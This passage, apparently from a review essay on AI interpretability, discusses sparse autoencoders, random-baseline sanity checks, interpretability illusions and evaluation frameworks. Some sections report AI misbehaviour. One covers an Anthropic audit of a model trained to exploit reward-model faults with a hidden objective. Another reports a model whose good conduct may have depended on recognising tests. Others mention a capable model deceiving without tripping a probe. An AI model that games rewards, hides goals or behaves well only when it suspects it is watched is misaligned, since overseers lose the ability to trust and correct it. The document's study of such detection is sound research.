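The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

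An invented example with two neurons and three directions shows why the penalty helps. The directions are (0.8, 0.6) for cats, (0.8, −0.6) for cars and (−1, 0) for trees. A picture of a cat produces activations of (1.6, 1.2) and a picture of a car produces (1.6, −1.2), so the first neuron has the same activation for both. The cat's activations equal 2 times the cat direction, but they also equal 3 times the cat direction plus 1 times the car direction plus 1.6 times the tree direction. The feature values add up to 2 in the first description and 5.6 in the second, so training favours the first, which contains only a cat.

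The features of a real SAE don't come labelled "cat" or "car", so researchers infer a feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it most. They can then strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described small patches of photographs as sums of a few learned patterns, using a similar penalty. The patterns resembled edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sparse coding searches for the best description of each new input, whereas an SAE learns to produce a description in a single step. This makes SAEs practical for the enormous number of activations in a language model. By mid-2024, researchers had used them on models with billions of parameters.

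### The dispute over credit

Language researchers complained that much of this work repeated earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their complaints, many from social media. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov criticised a paper on reading and controlling models' internal states for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of the field in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had each applied it to neural networks in 2020.

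Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation is mostly social. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research and had joined because they feared AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong or at invitation-only meetings, where language researchers were unlikely to see them. Some opposed publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

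According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models. Work on induction heads supports this. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer work with explaining how pairs of heads interact. The claim that the work was on a new scale is also fair, at least for SAEs.

The claim that causal validation was new is much weaker, because language researchers had altered activations to check the results of probes as early as 2018. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal explanations that experiments could refute. By that definition, Vig and colleagues' study of GPT-2 has a good claim to be mechanistic, while a deception probe with no causal test does not. But many researchers now call any study of a model's internals mechanistic, including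 probing.

Safety researchers had a new purpose: they wanted to know whether a model was hiding its abilities from them, which nobody studying BERT's grammar had needed to know. But they were still using older methods such as probing, and they could have avoided some mistakes by reading the earlier debate about baselines for probes.

### Two audits at Anthropic

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when the grading was faulty. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams who didn't know about this training then investigated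 the model.

Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. This is good evidence that auditors need more than a model's outputs, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because all three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the reward models' faults.

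Anthropic also used interpretability to examine a model before releasing it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the company's safety report on the model, describes internal features that responded to artificial or suspicious scenarios and had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The model sometimes said that it suspected a test, but examiners could not rely on it to do so. Suppressing the features might also have disturbed other parts of the model's computation, so the increase does not precisely measure how the model would behave outside tests.

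### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Neither audit required a complete account of how the model worked. Researchers disagree about whether they should still aim for one. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on measurable tasks related to safety, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks complete understanding.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose the pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), partly because SAEs had been less useful than they had hoped. The researchers now start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods first, such as using a probe or reading a model's written reasoning. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers were still making progress towards simpler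 and more faithful circuits.

The disagreement affects what researchers would do with a deception probe that performs well in realistic tests. A pragmatic researcher could use it as one safeguard among several and keep testing it on new cases. An ambitious researcher would also want to know what the probe detects, because a more capable model might deceive people without changing the probe's reading.

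## Does safety-motivated work meet a stricter standard of evidence?

A saliency map can look convincing on a network with random weights, and a probe can detect a property that the network never uses. Mechanistic researchers hope to avoid both problems by changing part of the model and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Barez and colleagues consider such interventions stronger evidence than observation alone. If suppressing a "deception" feature makes a model's answers honest, that seems more informative than a saliency map or a probe's accuracy.

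Safety-motivated work may not meet a higher standard of evidence, either because researchers don't apply the causal test to the tools they rely on or because a tool passes the test for the wrong reason.

### Features found in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model read passages that activate a feature and write a short description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and more accurate predictions give the feature a higher automatic interpretability score. Researchers don't intervene on the model being studied, so the score shows how well the description fits the feature, but not whether the model uses the feature.

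In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-model test to these scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave every token in the trained models a new random vector each time it appeared. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

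For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while those from the control were close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in small models. This fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. For example, a random transformer gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the word "goodness", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe the feature correctly. Similarly, the shape of a digit stayed visible in some saliency maps of random networks.

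Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ between trained and random models, so they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over distinct tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Training therefore changed what the autoencoders found, although the difference was not visible in the usual score.

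Language may also be an unusually easy case. Adam Karvonen and others trained autoencoders on transformers that process chess games, and extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because rare words tend to have specific meanings, so sparse features of text can make sense before a model has processed it. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

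### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. In one version the encoder directions kept their random starting values throughout training, and in another the decoder directions did. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

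They compared these versions with ordinary autoencoders on common tests. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single feature that best predicts it. In causal editing, the experimenter intervenes on the model, for example by copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, while trying not to disturb other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success in changing the intended fact and success in preserving the others.

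The headline results look devastating. The versions with random parts scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single random version achieved all of these scores, as the results for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B show:

| Autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
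|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version matched the trained autoencoder at editing, and its directions aren't fully random, because its decoder can still learn a good deal. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.68.

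The completely frozen versions did worse at editing than their raw scores make it seem, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, which averages 0.5. A score of 0.55 is therefore a small success, and 0.72 is a much larger one. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which mainly shows that hardly any of the edits worked.

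Sparse probing uses only the feature values, which come from the encoder. The headline figure of 0.69 came from a version with a trained encoder, so the fairer baseline is the frozen encoder's 0.64, which is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

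Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and partly random autoencoders, across two types of autoencoder and three layers in two models. The trained ones did significantly better in 21 of the 30 on sparse probing and 20 of the 30 on editing. Training usually helps, but if a researcher reports a score of 0.72 without a random baseline, readers can't tell how much it helped.

The same researchers also ran a test with known answers. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, then trained four types of autoencoder to find the directions. When all the directions were equally common, three types reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

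TopK's success shows that a sparse autoencoder can do what its inventors intended, at least in favourable conditions. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7 to 9%. TopK also had the advantage of being set to the correct average number of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports another synthetic experiment, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it kept rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. On real activations, partly random versions of TopK were again competitive, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's earlier advantage came from the artificial setup.

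A defender of autoencoders could object that testing single features is unfair because features carry meaning in groups. To address this objection, Korznikov and colleagues let the probe use the best five features instead of one. The best partly random version was only 3 to 8% behind the trained autoencoder, which they count as evidence against the objection. However, the gap was wider with five features than with one in five of their six settings, which gives the objection some support. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

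### When a successful intervention misleads

Researchers had warned of "interpretability illusions" before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and others showed that a neuron in BERT could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. For instance, the film reviews that activate a neuron most might all be complaints, while the encyclopaedia articles that do so might all be about ships. Someone who looked at only one collection would confidently give the neuron a label that didn't fit the other.

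Aleksandar Makelov and others found that interventions, which might seem to settle such questions, can create illusions of their own. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this can happen when a researcher patches a direction that combines two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching transfers the signal from the first to the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model never uses by itself.

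An invented model with three neurons shows the effect. The model answers "Mary" if its score y is positive and "John" if it is negative, where

y = w + 2v

The model uses neuron w to produce its answer. Neuron w is 1 when the answer should be Mary and −1 when it should be John. Neuron u always has the same value as w but connects to nothing. Neuron v is always 0. A researcher who doesn't know this studies u and v, and patches the direction (1, 1), which weights them equally.

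(u, v) is (1, 0) when the answer should be Mary and (−1, 0) when it should be John, so the two neurons sum to 1 in the Mary run and −1 in the John run. To copy the John run's sum into the Mary run along this direction, the researcher subtracts 1 from both neurons, which gives (0, −1). The score becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the model answers "John", as the researcher predicted.

The prediction came true even though the model never uses u or v to choose a name. Copying both neurons in full would have exposed the mistake, because (−1, 0) leaves y at 1. The illusion depends on giving v a value it never has in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend, among other controls, that interventions use naturally occurring replacement values.

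They recommend another control for sparse autoencoders. If a researcher edits a feature and feeds the model the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and this loss may cause part of the effect. The researcher can avoid it by adding only the edit to the original activations:

h′ = h + W₂(f′ − f)

where f and f′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and W₂ holds the features' directions.

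### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a well-controlled experiment may not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. The outputs for each possible circuit are:

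| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone and B alone each reproduce the network's output perfectly. They are equally small, so a researcher can't choose between them by preferring the smaller circuit. If she switches off A, the output stays the same because B compensates, and she may wrongly conclude that A does nothing. Only the last two columns, where she sets one unit to a value that conflicts with the input, show that the network uses both.

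The right interventions were easy to find here because the network has only two units. Maxime Méloux and others searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the networks were random. Many circuits remained after they selected for both accuracy and small size. An interchange intervention distinguishes between hypotheses better than switching parts off does, but two incompatible hypotheses can still both score highly.

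*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a behaviour overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce it alone. Underspecification is a different problem, in which several explanations fit the available data equally well. For example, if all the dishonest answers in a deception probe's training data mention rules and none of the honest ones do, the probe's accuracy on that data can't show whether it detects dishonesty or mentions of rules.

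Underspecification mainly affects probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by restricting the explanations they allow, for example to simpler ones. Overdetermination mainly affects circuit analysis and other causal methods. To address it, researchers need to use more varied interventions, and preferring simpler explanations may not help, as A and B show.

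Some mechanistic researchers believe that a network implements one true algorithm. The paper's argument is compatible with that belief, but anyone who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Testing for dead salmon

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

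Like the salmon, a BERT with random weights can produce spurious findings. The paper describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through such a model, averaging the token vectors in each layer, and looking for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, and a probe did better than guessing. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the spurious correlations. The harder cases are results that clearly beat guessing but are no better than the same analysis would produce on a random network.

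The proposed test runs the whole analysis on many random copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, a result passes at the 5% level if no more than four of them match it. Twenty copies are enough if none of them matches the result.

When the paper applied this test to the real BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. The probes used at most 1,000 sentences, and the words alone supply much of the information about parts of speech. Language researchers had already learned a similar lesson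 from control tasks and untrained networks.

A trained network can pass the test, as Pythia-160M did when a linear probe used its vectors to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random one.

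Besides using random weights as a comparison, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, randomly rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Most of these take little computing time. The paper recommends that researchers state which question an explanation answers, how poorly even the best explanation fits, how uncertain the result is and which rival explanations remain. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

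### Comparisons with simpler tools

A safety team may not care whether a model uses a given feature, as long as the feature helps detect dangerous models. The team then needs to know whether a simpler tool would detect them equally well.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and others compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on ordinary activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the autoencoder probes had an apparent advantage when their features were combined over a whole text, but that this advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens, using attention. In the same year, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite these results among their reasons for doubting that the features are meaningful.

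Simple methods have also done well at controlling models. To make a model answer in a chosen language, a researcher can calculate the average difference between its activations for that language and for others, then add it during generation. In a benchmark discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with autoencoder features. The two versions intervened at different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

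Barez and colleagues report a similarly disappointing result with AI agents that investigate other models. Giving the agents activation oracles, which translate activations into ordinary language, brought no clear benefit over studying the models' behaviour.

These contests don't measure the main attraction of autoencoders, which is that they need no labels. Researchers can use an autoencoder to find candidate features and then test them with other tools.

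### What a fuller evaluation would measure

Barez and colleagues complain that mechanistic studies often report selected examples, leave out obvious baselines and reward explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful. They propose to evaluate every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: how closely the importance assigned to each part matches the measured effect of changing it.
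- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase.
- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether changing them leaves other behaviour alone.
- Human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

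For causal validity, the main scores are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / original performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those parts / original performance

In the network with two copying units, A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher who reported only sufficiency would present A as the mechanism, and one who reported only necessity would dismiss it. Researchers need both scores to see that the network has a backup. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to compare these scores with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size.

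The stability of an explanation can be hard to judge because the model's output may change too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym could change which features were most active in all five model families tested. But GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of these edits, so some of the changes in features may have accurately reflected changes in the model's behavior.

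The framework is a proposal, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation might cost too much for large studies. Its last dimension requires slow, expensive user studies like those in explainable AI.

Completeness is especially important in a safety examination, because deception could be in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Barez and colleagues advise an examiner who finds no circuit for deception to limit her claim to the connections she searched, such as the tenth with the highest attribution scores, rather than report that the model has no such circuit. Features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception.

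Even a very detailed account may be incomplete. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and others explained how small networks had learned group operations, such as addition and the combining of rotations. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team showed in 2025 that both had missed something. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and they solved problems with exact answers. But the later teams could correct the earlier ones only because each account made definite claims about the computation. A heat map seldom implies a claim precise enough to refute in this way.

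At its best, then, safety-motivated work does meet a stricter standard than most heat maps and probes. Much of its everyday evidence, including automatic interpretability scores, does not meet that standard. The four traditions also want different things from an explanation, which leads them into different mistakes:

| Tradition | Goal | Audience | What counts as success | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
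| Explainable AI | Explain a system's decisions | Users, developers, regulators and people affected by the decisions | People understand, contest or improve decisions | Accepting a plausible reason that the model did not use |
| Saliency maps | Show which parts of an input mattered | Computer vision researchers, developers and specialists such as radiologists | The map marks what the network relies on and changes when the network does | Mistaking the outline of an object for evidence of what the network learned |
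| Probing of BERT | Find out what a model has learned about language | Language researchers | A probe recovers a property better than it does from suitable baselines | Concluding that the model uses whatever a probe can decode |
| Safety-motivated interpretability | Detect or prevent dangerous behaviour | Safety researchers and examiners | Interventions have the predicted effects, or a monitor keeps working in new situations | Mistaking a well-labelled feature or a successful edit for the model's own mechanism, or a partial search for proof of safety |
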